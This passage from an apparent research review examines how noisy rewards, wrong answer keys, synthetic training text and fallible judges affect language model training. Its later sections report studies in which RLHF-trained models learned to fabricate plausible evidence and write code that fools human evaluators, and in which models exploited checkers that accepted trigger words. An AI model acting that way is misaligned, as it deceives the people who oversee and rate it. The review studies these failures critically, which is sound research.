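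*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to study what a model can already do. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens and gave coin-toss rewards for 500 steps. They presented the tokens either alone or after an instruction to solve the maths problem. An OLMo 2 model ended with sharply different accuracy in the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The random tokens had no content to remember, so the difference must have come from the instruction. According to the paper, a prompt can elicit useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce. The starting model also mattered, since two versions of a model changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers and rewards.

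These accounts differ on what the training brings out and how, but none of them implies that random rewards carry information about which answers are right.

### Wrong answer keys that were partly right

The gain of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers is harder to explain than the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss, because rewarding wrong answers should teach the model mistakes. Zhu and Kang checked by hand 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in the key that Shao and colleagues had used, and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

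The researchers then filtered the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge compared these with the supposedly wrong answers. The researchers inspected 100 of the judge's decisions, corrected its instructions and repeated the process until they found no errors in a new sample of 100. They excluded 16.4% of the original set, which left 12,769 problems with answers judged wrong. This share is surprisingly low given the first sample, because if it were the true figure, a random 20 answers would include eight or more right ones only about 1% of the time. Some right answers may therefore have survived the filter. If so, training on only wrong answers would do more harm than they measured.

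Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the filtered key. It scored 9 points below the clean baseline on MATH-500, and 10 and 8.5 points below it on the mathematics competitions AIME and AMC. An appendix gives 8.6, 11.4 and 8.9 points instead, so the figures are uncertain by about a point. On the first attempt, the trained model still did better than the starting model, probably because it had learned the format. Training that rewarded only the format did at least as well, and up to 5.6 points better on some tests.

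The loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Answers also became shorter. On AIME, they averaged 1,343 tokens after clean training and 932 after training on the wrong answer key. Correct rewards increased the number of problems the model could solve in several attempts, while the wrong key reduced it. This suggests that the wrong key made the model more consistent but not more capable.

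These results show that training on a wrong answer key is harmful, but they don't show how much of Shao and colleagues' gain came from correct answers in their wrong key. Their model trained on wrong answers ended 5 points below the one trained on correct answers, while the gap for Zhu and Kang was 9 points. The two teams used different training software, and Zhu and Kang do not report a run with the unfiltered key, which would have isolated the filter's effect.

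### Two kinds of random reward

Zhu and Kang also replaced each answer in the key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. The model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy, even though they stopped training after two passes through the data instead of three. Shao and colleagues' random rewards, which were random in a different sense, had produced a gain of 21.4 points.

Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random, with the same chance for right and wrong answers. When the answer key contains a random number instead, a right answer almost never earns a reward, because the random number rarely equals the right answer. The few rewards go mostly to wrong answers, and GRPO amplifies them. If one answer in a group of 16 earns a reward, its advantage is +3.87, while the others get −0.26 each. A wrong answer that happens to match the key can therefore cause a large update in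 the wrong direction, which may explain the collapse.

Clipping may contribute to the difference. According to their listed settings, Zhu and Kang made only one update from each batch of answers. Every ratio ρ is therefore 1 at the update, well inside the band, so clipping has almost no effect. If clipping caused the gains from coin tosses, it could not have produced similar gains in these runs.

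### Existing algorithms and human errors

Some researchers had proposed changes to GRPO to make it more tolerant of errors. Zhu and Kang tested five of these methods, Dr. GRPO, TIS, DAPO, SAPO and PGFC, with half of the answer key wrong. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below the clean baseline. PGFC corrects rewards using an estimate of the error rate, and it failed even with the true rate. It assumes that errors occur at random, but these errors depended on the question.

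The result is less informative about DAPO and SAPO because both change how clipping works, and clipping had almost no effect with one update per batch. A fair test would require several updates from each batch.

Zhu and Kang then studied human errors in the 600 database-query items, 372 of which they had corrected. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected items, and tested them on a corrected benchmark. Models trained on the original items scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower. With PGFC, the gap was 5.1% to 16.3%.

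This is stronger evidence about what happens in practice than the mathematics experiments, because the errors are real and the result holds across five models from four developers. But it compares each model only with its clean baseline, so it doesn't show whether the original items made the models worse than they were before training. The training was also unusually repetitive, with ten passes over the same 600 items and their errors.

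### Verdicts flipped afresh each time

Plesner and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from programming exercises. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three automatic tests, and measured the average share of tests it passed on 90 other problems. For each training problem, the model wrote 16 programs. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, the researchers either inverted every test result for all 16 programs, with probability p, or left them all unchanged. The table gives the average score from two evaluations late in training, over three to six runs per setting. Before training, the model scored 0.487.

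| Groups flipped | Average score | Against the clean baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 points | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 points | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 points | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 points | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 points | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 points | −107.3 to +0.3 |

With up to 20% noise, the average loss stayed within one point, but the intervals include losses of three or four points. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs. The test had only 90 problems, so results on other problems could differ more. At 50% noise, the runs varied so much that the interval includes losses larger than are possible, but the average score still fell below the starting model's.

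Two smaller checks gave similar results but are weak evidence. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training. Its best score was 0.600 with correct rewards, 0.604 with 5% of groups flipped and 0.603 with 30% flipped. Each of these three scores comes from one run, and they all lie within one question of each other. On the programming problems, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 with correct rewards but fell to 0.505 by the end of training. Because its score dropped this much even with correct rewards, it is hard to tell what effect the wrong ones had.

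### Why whole-group flips partly cancel

When a whole group flips, each reward r becomes 1 − r. The order of the answers reverses, but the spread of the rewards stays the same, so every advantage A becomes −A. The average advantage is therefore

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

The same factor describes random flips in labels and preferences. At p = 0.2, the average push points in the right direction and is 60% as strong as with correct rewards, and at p = 0.5 it is zero.

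The formula describes one encounter with a problem, but training repeats each problem many times, about 33 under the settings that Plesner and colleagues list. If verdicts flip independently, the chance that a problem has more inverted than correct encounters is about 0.005% at 20% noise, 0.8% at 30% and 12% at 40%. This rough calculation treats all encounters as equally important, but it shows why the damage could be negligible at 20% noise and substantial at 40%.

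Clipping breaks the simple scaling. If ℓ is the clipped objective for one token, its average under whole-group flips is

(1 − 2p) · ℓ(ρ, A) − p · |A| · D(ρ)

where D(ρ) is the distance of the ratio from the band, or zero inside it. The first update from each batch starts with every ratio at 1, so the second term is absent. Plesner and colleagues seem to have made about eight updates per batch, and in the later ones some ratios can leave the band. At p = 0.5, only the second term remains, and it pulls ratios back towards the band. Shao and colleagues' explanation of the gains from coin tosses relies on this same pull.

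Clipping may limit the damage from noisy rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment without clipping in which independently flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

The scaling fails for two other reasons. Plesner and colleagues gave a penalty of −0.25 to answers without a proper block of code, and never flipped it. The model could still learn the format at 50% noise, which may be why its best score in those runs averaged 0.599, well above where it started. They also used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the size of each step to recent gradients, so a 40% smaller gradient need not produce a 40% smaller step.

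### Scattered flips

Plesner and colleagues also compared flip patterns at a 10% rate on a second model, GLM4 9B. The table gives the score at the last evaluation for each of the four patterns.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every test for all 16 programs | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all 16 programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
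| Every test for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact gaps mean little. But both models did better with the two patterns that affect all 16 programs alike than with the two that do not.

A likely reason is that flipping rewards separately produces random updates on problems the model has already mastered. Suppose all 16 programs are correct. If all their rewards flip together, the programs still get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. If each reward flips separately with a probability of 10%, at least one flips about 81% of the time. If exactly one flips, that program gets an advantage of −3.87 even though it is correct. As the model improves, more of its groups contain only correct programs, and most of these groups then produce random updates.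 Flipping one test for all 16 programs still gives every program in such a group the same reward, which would explain why that pattern did little harm.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the rates of false acceptances and false rejections separately, but their method cannot show which error is worse. For each group, they decided once whether to reject every right result and once whether to accept every wrong one. If only one of these happens, all rewards in the group are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. If both happen, the rewards are inverted. Swapping the two error rates does not change the probability of either outcome, so Rad and colleagues' finding that false acceptances did more damage in programming still lacks an independent test.

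### Two models as verifiers

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the automatic tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen3 8B peaked at a score of 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and declined to 0.652, while the reward from the verifier kept rising. Both results are well above the starting score of 0.487, but the result with the smaller verifier was about 23 points below the clean baseline.

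Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the correct programs they checked, but a much larger share of the programs the smaller one accepted were incorrect. That might explain the difference, but each verifier checked programs from the model it was training, and a worse model gives its verifier more incorrect programs to accept. There was also only one run for each verifier. To compare them properly, the researchers would have needed to test both on the same programs.

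The verifiers ran at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely output. If a verifier accepted an incorrect program once, it would normally accept it again. If the error had come from a random flip of the reward, the same program would probably have been rejected the next time.

### Fixed errors and redrawn errors

This difference explains much of why Zhu and Kang's results differ from those of Plesner and colleagues. If 20% of the answers in a key are wrong, the same questions reward a particular wrong answer and never the right one in every pass through the data, so Youden's index is negative for those questions. If 20% of verdicts are instead flipped at random each time a question comes up, training favours the right answer to almost every question over time.

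As expected, the two kinds of error also produced different curves as the noise rate rose. With wrong keys, the accuracy loss grew gradually from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With redrawn flips, it was small up to 30% and then grew abruptly. At a rate of 50%, redrawn flips did more harm than wrong keys, lowering accuracy by more than 50 points on average, compared with about 3 to 7 points. A half-wrong key still has correct answers for half of the questions, whereas flipping half of all verdicts leaves no question with a useful signal.

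At low rates, the results don't conflict. Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points at 10% is well inside Plesner and colleagues' interval for the same rate. The papers' titles differ more than these measurements do, since one calls noisy data "destructive" and the other calls an imperfect verifier "good enough".

The effect of a wrong answer key also depends on which wrong answers it contains. If the model never produces the keyed answer, every attempt fails, all advantages are zero, and the question is wasted but does no harm. A key made from the model's own mistakes rewards answers that the model already tends to give. Human errors in database queries probably fall between these cases, since a model will reproduce some of them and never produce others.

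The most harmful errors may be those that a model can learn to trigger. *Checking the Checkers* describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who made a checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The size of the drop depended on how often the model already used the word and on how much reward it gained by doing so. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

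None of these teams compared fixed and redrawn errors at the same rates on the same model and task. The explanation fits the theory and the shapes of the curves, but the two papers also differ in their subjects, models and rewards.

### Task, model and starting accuracy

Starting accuracy may explain some of the apparent tolerance of wrong rewards. The next table shows how much of the gain from correct rewards was lost in several experiments. In one of these, by Lv and colleagues and described in *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions.

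| Experiment | Errors | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with errors | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions flipped | 71.0 points | 67.2 points | 5% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups flipped | 40.3 points | 38.3 points | 5% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 40% of groups flipped | 40.3 points | 31.9 points | 21% |
| Shao and colleagues | Coin toss for each answer | 29.1 points | 21.4 points | 26% |
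| Rad and colleagues | 20% of wrong answers accepted, 10% of right ones rejected | 8.0 points | 5.8 points | 28% |

The two experiments that lost only 5% had the largest gains to begin with, and much of those gains may have had little to do with solving problems. A starting score of 4.8% on MATH-500 probably reflects the format of the answers more than the model's mathematical ability. Plesner and colleagues saw early answers run out of space before reaching a solution, and they say they cannot separate progress in finishing answers from progress in programming. A model may learn to finish and format its answers from very noisy rewards. Rad and colleagues' model had less to gain and lost a larger share of that gain at a lower error rate.

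The choice of model limits all these conclusions. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen3, the family Plesner and colleagues trained, has also memorised mathematics benchmarks, although nobody has shown that it memorised the programming problems. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, although the (1 − 2p) formula predicts only slower learning at that rate.

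## Experiments with synthetic text in training

When a model learns by imitating synthetic text rather than from rewards, it learns errors the same way it learns correct statements, unless someone filters the text first. Most of the experiments below did not filter the text, so they show the effect of training on unchecked text.

### A small model retrained on its own output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that made model collapse widely known. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on that output. They repeated this for at least nine generations, with five runs per setting.

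They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a value of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after training on the real articles. The paper describes training on generated text alone as "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If this means a rise of 20 to 28 points, later models ended at about 54 to 62 and lost roughly 40% to 50% of the reduction in loss that real text had brought. It could also mean a rise from 20 to 28, but that doesn't fit the value of 34 reached with real articles. On either reading, the later models were worse than the model trained on real text but much better than OPT-125m before fine-tuning.

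In a second setting, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. But these models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason the decline was small.

Successive generations also produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with a small amount that the first model would almost never have produced. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. But the first model, trained only on real articles, had already misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. Shumailov and colleagues did not count the true statements in any model's output.

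Developers rarely train models this way. In the setting with no original data, each generation's text replaced all earlier training text, and no new human writing was added. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so loses unusual wording faster than random sampling does. They built later generations on a model they had already fine-tuned, which they say could make collapse more pronounced. The design was mild in one respect, though, because every continuation started from a real block of Wikipedia text, so the original articles still influenced the output.

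Starting each generation from the same base model seems to limit the damage. *SIGMA* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind in which the output narrowed only mildly over 50 generations. The experiment measured how widely the texts spread out when another model converted them into vectors, which does not show whether the texts were accurate.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained sequences of models, including language models, and found that collapse no longer occurred when they added each round's synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. This agrees with their theory of accumulation. They generated all their synthetic data by random sampling rather than beam search, which could partly explain differences from Shumailov and colleagues' results.

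As in the theory, a model trained on accumulated data can still perform worse than one trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a study by Kazdan and colleagues in which this happened to the final model.

### A single round at larger scale

Most synthetic text in pre-training comes from a different model and goes through training once. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied this case with over 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters. They point out that Dohmatob and colleagues' earlier evidence of harm from a 1% synthetic share came from a 124-million-parameter model trained on a dataset of simple stories.

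Their real data came from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, turned some of these pages into three kinds of synthetic text:

- articles that rephrased a page in the style of Wikipedia
- question-and-answer lists that covered a page's contents
- textbook chapters on a topic taken from a page

The researchers trained models on each kind alone, on web text alone, and on mixtures that were one third or two thirds synthetic. They measured the loss on 14 kinds of English text and on Wikipedia articles. For models with 1 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

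loss = B/D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β are constants. They fitted it on runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and it predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.41%.

At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The improvement in loss is smaller than the speedup, because loss falls slowly as data grows. If the data exponent β were 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would only halve the part of the loss that more data can remove.

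Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbook text alone was clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbook text overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not. In their discussion, Kang and colleagues nevertheless treat textbook mixtures as evidence of model collapse, which fits the two-thirds mixture better than the one-third one.

In about 400 further runs, the researchers looked for the best share of synthetic text. For Wikipedia-style text, it was about 30% at every scale tested. For question-and-answer text, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbook text, it was often below 5% in small runs but rose with scale. The listed shares include 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so the 30% figure was presumably interpolated.

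Larger models did not reliably produce better training text. Researchers had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures containing up to 20% rephrased text. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model led to a lower loss than text from the 3-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter model for Wikipedia-style text and about the same for question-and-answer text. These training runs used only 5 billion tokens, so the ranking might change with longer training.

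The choice of baseline may explain some of the benefit of rephrasing. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as their baseline, and they liken rephrasing to aggressive filtering because it removes clutter and incoherent writing. Well-filtered web text might have produced some of the same improvement, but they did not test it.

None of these results measures factual accuracy. If a model's probability for the right year in a 500-token article falls from 50% to 5%, the loss on that token rises by 2.3, but the average loss over the article rises by less than 0.005. A model could therefore get many dates wrong while its overall loss improves. Kang and colleagues list factual errors in synthetic text as a risk, but they did not check the text or ask the trained models factual questions.

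### Rephrasing and writing from scratch

A model that rephrases a document has the facts in its prompt and mainly has to preserve them, whereas a model that writes from scratch has to draw the facts from its own parameters. Kang and colleagues' method for generating textbooks is close to writing from scratch, because the generator wrote an outline from a web page and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone.

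This matters most for rare facts. Suppose that 95% of the statements on a set of web pages are true, and a generator preserves 98% of them when rephrasing. About 93% of its statements are then true, whether the facts are common or rare. If the same generator writes from memory and recalls 90% of common facts but only 40% of rare ones, most of its statements about rare facts will be false. (These numbers are invented.)

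A mistake in rephrasing usually affects one page, and other pages about the same fact can outweigh it in training. But if the generator has learned a fact wrongly, the error is systematic, and the generator can repeat it whenever it writes about the topic.

Kang and colleagues' published samples contain errors in both a rephrased web page and a textbook outline. The web page advertises a Porsche part with "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". In the question-and-answer version, the question is what the stock unit's cooling area is, and the answer is 100% more than the stock unit. The textbook outline lists the Gulf Coast League, which is a league, as one of a baseball team's two training fields. A generator writing the chapter from this outline would have no source text to correct the error.

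Newly written text can contain many errors, as did the study-abroad conversations that Hosen used for training. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of Phi-4, which was trained partly on textbook-style text, acknowledged that such text can have limited factual grounding and increase the risk of hallucination.

However, rephrasing does not correct a false source, and it may even make the source more persuasive. Readers can often recognise an advertisement by its style, and models may learn to do so too, but rephrasing removes that clue because the prompt for Wikipedia-style text specifies the same style for every source. In the Porsche sample, the seller's advertisement becomes an encyclopedic article that still presents the product as superior.

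Where the facts come from could partly explain why textbook text did worse in Kang and colleagues' experiments. But the textbook chapters also differed from the web pages in style, structure and choice of topics, any of which could have raised the loss. A direct test would be to train one model on rephrased documents and another on new texts written about the same facts without the documents, then ask both models about those facts.

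### Facts lost over repeated rounds

According to *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper about detecting synthetic training data, earlier work found a "fluency-versus-facts divergence" in language models under recursive training. This means the writing stays fluent while the facts go wrong. The paper's review of that work gives no figures for the effect.

*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) measured factual accuracy directly and found a more complicated result. The researchers divided a set of human-written texts into equal parts and trained Llama and Gemma models with about 1 billion parameters in six stages. At each stage after the first, the latest model regenerated all the data from the previous stage, and the researchers added one new part of human text. The share of human text therefore fell from 100% to about 17%.

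The test of factual memory used five questions for each paragraph of the human text. Each question had a context, a true continuation and a false one, and the model was right if it gave the true continuation a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The table compares scores after the first and last stages of ordinary training. The mixed texts combined Wikipedia articles with commonsense and mathematics exercises.

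| Test | Llama, Wikipedia text | Llama, mixed text | Gemma, mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 75.1% → 63.3% | 76.3% → 72.1% | 73.1% → 71.0% |
| Commonsense | 58.5% → 45.7% | 63.1% → 52.0% | 65.0% → 53.4% |
| Mathematics | – | 8.1% → 5.9% | 6.2% → 3.9% |
| Facts from the human texts | 64.0% → 69.2% | 63.6% → 68.7% | 64.1% → 71.6% |

The total factual score rose while the grammar and commonsense scores fell, the opposite of a model staying fluent while becoming less factually accurate. The factual score probably rose because each stage added new human text, so later models had seen more of the facts in the test.

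The models lost older facts, which the total does not show. They regenerated the first part of the data at every stage, so after the first stage they saw it only in increasingly altered copies. Between the first and second generation, Llama's accuracy on questions about this part fell below 75%, the level that Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues define as failure. With a modified loss function that ignores tokens the model already predicts confidently, accuracy took about three stages to fall that far. According to the abstract, this method lets models tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data, but in the results that figure refers to the time until this failure. The paper's conclusion gives 1.7 times.

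Synthetic text may not have caused all of these losses. Each stage involved ten passes through the data, which could make a model forget older facts or general skills even if all the text were real. Testing this would have required a baseline trained through the same six stages on the original texts instead of regenerated ones. The factual test is also easier than answering a question, because a model can score a true sentence higher than a false one without being able to write the true one.

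### Stable accuracy with misplaced confidence

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found almost no change in accuracy when they repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own unchecked answers. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 general-knowledge questions, fine-tuned it on those answers, and repeated the process four more times, each time using the latest model. Average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions outside the training set fell from 57.3% to 56.7%.

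Although the overall score hardly changed, the model's confidence became less reliable. Among the fifth of its answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, which means about one and a half times as many errors.

Sumit and colleagues show that training on one's own output need not cause overconfidence. If a model trains on exact random samples y from its own distribution p, the average update is

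Σ p(y) · ∇log p(y) = ∇Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Their standard procedure differed from this ideal in two ways. It trained on each sampled answer twice, and it left out unlikely tokens when sampling. Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's generated answers fell by 60%. In a run that removed both differences, it stayed flat. There was only one such run, but it agrees with the equation.

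The stable accuracy may be weak evidence that self-training is safe, because the test questions did not cover what the model was trained on. When the researchers replaced half of the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers in every round, accuracy ended at 56.9%, practically the same as without them. If that many reference answers did not raise accuracy, unchecked answers might not lower it much either. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested facts from the training texts themselves, which is a better way to find damage to particular facts.

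### An unreliable threshold of 20%

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, conclude that up to 20% synthetic data is safe and that performance declines quickly above 30%. They report about 300 training runs, over one to three rounds, with Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested the models on common sense, mathematics, factual questions, reading and programming. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's factual score after one round was 36.7 with no synthetic data, 35.4 with 20%, 32.1 with 30% and 26.8 with 50%.

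These numbers need caution because the paper lists the 6.9-billion-parameter model's mathematics accuracy after one round with 30% synthetic data as 19.3% in some tables and 23.8% in another. The lower figure supports one of the paper's main conclusions, that accuracy declines sharply at 30%, while the higher figure supports another, that calibration worsens before accuracy does. If accuracy had already fallen from 24.1% to 19.3% in the first round, calibration would have given no early warning. Sumit and colleagues also tested whether calibration worsens first and found support in only one of three runs.

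Du and colleagues' formula for the safe share of synthetic data does not match their own results. It gives 10.6% to 15.8% for the four model sizes, but they say they fitted it to thresholds ranging from 15% to 27%. They also describe Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generation, and their paper does not link to code or data that others could use to check the results.

Even if the figures were correct, they wouldn't show whether the synthetic data or the reduced amount of real data caused the effect. Synthetic examples replaced real ones in a dataset of fixed size, so a model trained with 50% synthetic data had only half as much real data. A control with the same reduced amount of real data and no synthetic data could have separated the two effects. The paper therefore provides no sound basis for a 20% limit, and its results don't conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding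 that about 30% rephrased text can be useful. Du and colleagues used unfiltered examples that the model had written itself, while Kang and colleagues used rephrased web pages and measured loss.

### From small models to large ones

Experiments with small models can show that a mechanism exists. For example, Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeated training on generated text can narrow a language model's output, and Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues showed that a model can lose older facts without the loss showing in its total score. Neither result shows how fast a model a thousand times larger would deteriorate.

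In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the effect of synthetic text changed with scale. A mixture with two thirds rephrased text became slightly better than one with one third as the amount of training data grew, but slightly worse as the models got larger. The advantage of making a third of the mixture textbook text also seemed to shrink in larger models. They extended their curves to 400 billion parameters, over 130 times the size of the largest model they trained, and to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times their longest run. The formulas predicted the largest tested runs well, but those runs were only slightly beyond the range of the data used to fit the formulas.

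The model that generates the text also matters. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a model with about 7 billion parameters wrote text for models with at most 3 billion, so the smaller models could learn from a more capable one. The same mixture might help less when a developer is training the most capable model available, because there is no stronger model to generate the text.

Short experiments can miss slow losses. If accuracy fell by half a point per round, the total loss after five rounds would be 2.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance on a test of 600 questions. After 50 rounds, it would be 25 points. But multiplying a small loss by the number of rounds can exaggerate the danger, because in practice developers add new human text, keep old data and change generators between rounds.

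## Experiments with fallible judges

Developers need a judge to filter synthetic text, and judges make mistakes. Unlike a random generator, which flips labels regardless of what the answer contains, people and small models err for reasons such as too little time or a preference for confident answers. A model in training can learn to exploit these weaknesses. People can also be careless about their own choices. Wu found that most participants did not notice a swapped response.

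Researchers still need to know the right answers to measure the damage from a judge's errors, so they choose tasks with an answer key and limit the judge's time, information or ability. The resulting errors are more realistic than injected ones, but the researchers no longer control how many there are or where they fall.

### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, to train Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

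In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose one of two possible answers, and argued for it. Thirty-five paid evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and had dropped candidates who did badly in a trial phase.

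These evaluators judged the models but did not provide the training reward. For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar questions and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, the model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

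| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of wrong answers cannot explain the increase.

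An error rate of e corresponds to a Youden's index of 1 − 2e if about half of the answers in the reading task were right, as expected from guessing between two options. On that assumption, the evaluators' index fell from 0.18 to 0.04 with the Chatbot Arena reward, and from 0.14 to −0.17 with the other reward model. In Rad and colleagues' theory, further training on verdicts with a negative index would make the model less accurate.

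The evaluators' explanations suggest how training changed the models' answers. Both the original and the trained reading model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted its own answer, while the trained model's was consistent and included plausible statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one case, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

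Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, but with so few people, the average increase only just reached statistical significance. Lack of effort does not explain the errors, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

### The control with correct rewards

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correct rewards, given only for right answers and programs that passed every test. They had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the flawed rewards, so reinforcement learning alone was not the problem.

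In the reading task, this control is less informative than it looks. The correct reward depended only on the model's chosen answer, so it did not encourage better arguments. Evaluators often found the model's arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as a rejection. Some of the difference may therefore come from weak arguments rather than greater honesty.

### A reward model that never saw the story

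*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll for the ICLR 2026 conference, reports serious problems in the reading experiment. They re-ran the Chatbot Arena version with the original code, but without human evaluators. The reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly, but the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

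The code had cut the stories' average length to about a tenth of the original. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened ones in the training set lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

In a corrected run, the reward model and the model in training both received the full story. The researchers also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing story explains most of the difference. But accuracy in that run did not fall as the reward rose, so the decline in the original setup also depended on the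 older model or its prompts.

Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten their training texts, and that they had withheld the story on purpose because real raters have no time to check long sources. This is a fair description of some rating work, but the original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented the setup as ordinary practice.

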